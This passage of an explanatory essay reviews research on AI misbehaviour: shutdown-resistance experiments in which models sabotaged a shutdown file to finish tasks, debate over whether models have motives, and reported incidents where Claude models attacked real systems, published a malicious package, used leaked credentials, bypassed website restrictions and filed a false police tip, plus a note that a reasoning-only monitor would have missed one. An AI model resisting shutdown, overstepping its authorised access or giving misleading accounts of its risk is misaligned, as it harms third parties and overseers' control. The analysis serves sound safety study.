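| User says in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| User says allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The 7% is less alarming than it seems because in many of the other runs the model only tried to submit its answers early or save its work. In some runs of the second version, the model went further and tried to rename the shutdown file or make it impossible to run. Whenever it failed to comply in that version, its reasoning mentioned needing to finish the task or keep its progress. In 89% of those runs, its reasoning also raised the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

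Clearer instructions also stopped the resistance in o3 and o4-mini over 500 runs each. But besides giving shutdown priority, the edit told the model to keep requesting problems, because Gemini had sometimes treated doing nothing as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the earlier failures may therefore have been attempts to comply.

The last two rows of the table are the best evidence against a strong drive to survive. Such a drive should have appeared when the model learned it would be wiped, or when it had finished its work and had nothing to lose by resisting. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate in each version is probably below 0.3%. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that this doesn't rule out a weak preference that instructions easily override, or resistance in other situations. They also think Gemini may have realised the threat wasn't real.

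Palisade published its own follow-up at about the same time, reporting that clearer instructions had reduced the resistance in its experiments but not eliminated it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their own environment and found it worked less well than theirs, which they took as more evidence that the behaviour depends on wording. Palisade's researchers concluded that resistance may arise and be difficult to remove in some leading systems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some systems resist in some situations, but argues that most of the results for twelve other models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

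Commenters on the DeepMind post raised a different objection. One argued that the models had resisted shutdown because staying on helps with almost any task, which is why people had worried that models would resist shutdown. On this view, a clear instruction outweighed that reasoning but didn't show that it was absent, and nobody can write an instruction against every harmful action that might help with a task. One of the post's authors replied that a model protecting its current task is much less worrying than one that wants to survive whatever its task, because users can control the first with instructions. The commenter thought this difference mattered less than the author did, since a model could rediscover the value of staying on in every new conversation.

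They largely agree about what happened but disagree about how dangerous it is. A model could resist in order to finish its task, without having a survival drive, and still do harm.

Another commenter said the advance instruction to allow the shutdown was not very ambiguous, since a student told to let someone take their pen during a quiz would not try to hide it. The reply compared the situation to an escape room, where players expect surprises to be part of the puzzle. This fits what Gemini wrote in its reasoning, although a model that treats a real order as a game would also be dangerous. A third suggestion was to give the model a goal through further training instead of instructions, which one author expected would produce stronger resistance.

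### Motives borrowed from people

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that research on deception, self-preservation and similar behaviour often lacks the controls that would rule out simpler explanations. They use the shutdown experiments as an example. A model could resist shutdown because it has an internal goal, but also because its instructions were unclear, because it was playing a role, or because training had rewarded a habit of finishing tasks.

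They also object that words like "intention" have no agreed definition for a computer program, so researchers measure something else and keep the human word. The results can also depend on how answers are scored. When Gupta and colleagues scored the same set of answers with different automated judges and cut-offs, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. The critics accept the use of human terms but want the evidence to match the claim. Showing that a model does something takes less evidence than showing that a particular internal mechanism made it do so.

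The essay on warning shots includes a more basic problem raised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. A model may not have one consistent view of what it is doing. One part of the network could drive an action while another represents the judgement that the action is wrong, or the model could represent a belief at one position in the text and not at another. The question of what "the model" knew may then have no single answer.

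In reply, the essay defines a motive as a simple factor that helps to explain a model's behaviour in many different situations. Calling Kimi lazy in this sense means predicting that it will take fewer shortcuts when there is less work, a prediction that could have failed. It is not a claim about how Kimi feels. This approach works less well for knowledge, which matters because the distinction between mistake and misalignment depends on what the model knows. A model can give one answer when asked whether an action is harmful and then act as though the answer were different.

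### A belief that changed little

"The model was confused" is also a claim about a state of mind, so it needs evidence too. Anthropic accepted an explanation of this kind too readily in July 2026, after Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. In these exercises, the model has to find a hidden piece of data by attacking a made-up target. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left it open. Anthropic first reported that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation, which is what Claude had written in its reasoning.

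In September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked login details that the model used to get into a security company's database.

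Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident in isolation, and they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgment in its reasoning only three times, or for about 1% of its actions. The comparison is suggestive but not decisive, because the original model had been told that it was in a simulation, which gave it a fair reason to doubt evidence that the copies could take at face value.

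Reruns with edited evidence are more informative. Adding signs that the internet was real, just before the model settled on its plan, raised the share of runs in which it wrote that its target might be real, from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead at about the same rate with or without those signs, in roughly 45% of runs, so its stated belief doesn't explain its behaviour very well. The statements about survival in the blackmail experiments had a similar weakness.

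The belief did matter in the extreme case. When Anthropic added a line saying the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder that only the listed systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it came right before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. This suggests the model was partly just continuing what it had started.

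The case doesn't fit either definition well. Mythos 5 may not have known that it was harming real people, but it continued despite having good reason to think it might be. Anthropic describes this as recklessness and biased reasoning about the evidence. It found no attempt to hide anything and no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. When the model admitted a possible risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, the model withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

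Other models in the same set of incidents had different explanations for similar acts. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often, as one would expect if it had misunderstood its permission. Anthropic still considered the model reckless for never checking its assumption.

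An investigator who accepts confusion as an explanation should identify the information that would have cleared it up, then check that the behaviour stops when the model has that information. An automated monitor that only read Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed the incident, because the reasoning made it seem that no real harm was taking place.

### Unintended actions on real websites

A more recent report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), leaves the question of motive more open. It describes actions that Claude models took on real websites during tests and internal work. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions to reach data, submitted a sensitive form, and used link-shortening services to avoid a tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.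 Anthropic says the effects were minimal.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that most of these actions were forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. This describes what the actions have in common but leaves open whether the models knew that the workarounds were unwelcome. In one case, Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. The model might have assumed that anything it could reach was allowed, as Opus 4.7 did with its target, or it might have known that this wasn't allowed and done it anyway.

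Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One was a police page for tips about unsolved murders. The model submitted a tip saying it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, but says further analysis may change its view.

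The instructions offer some support for this. They banned logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out forms, and Haiku left the name and contact fields empty. It is harder to tell whether the model considered that a detective might read the tip. An investigator could rerun the task with a line on the page saying that officers follow up every submission. If Haiku stopped submitting false tips, it had probably overlooked the consequences. If it continued at the same rate, the innocent explanation would look weaker, though Mythos 5's behaviour suggests trying an unmistakable warning as well as a mild one.

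A company that investigates its own model has an interest in finding an innocent explanation, and outsiders usually can't repeat the tests. Anthropic has agreed to give the evaluation group METR access to transcripts and staff so that it can investigate the security incidents independently. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate case, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs. Anthropic published it alongside an independent report on the same case.
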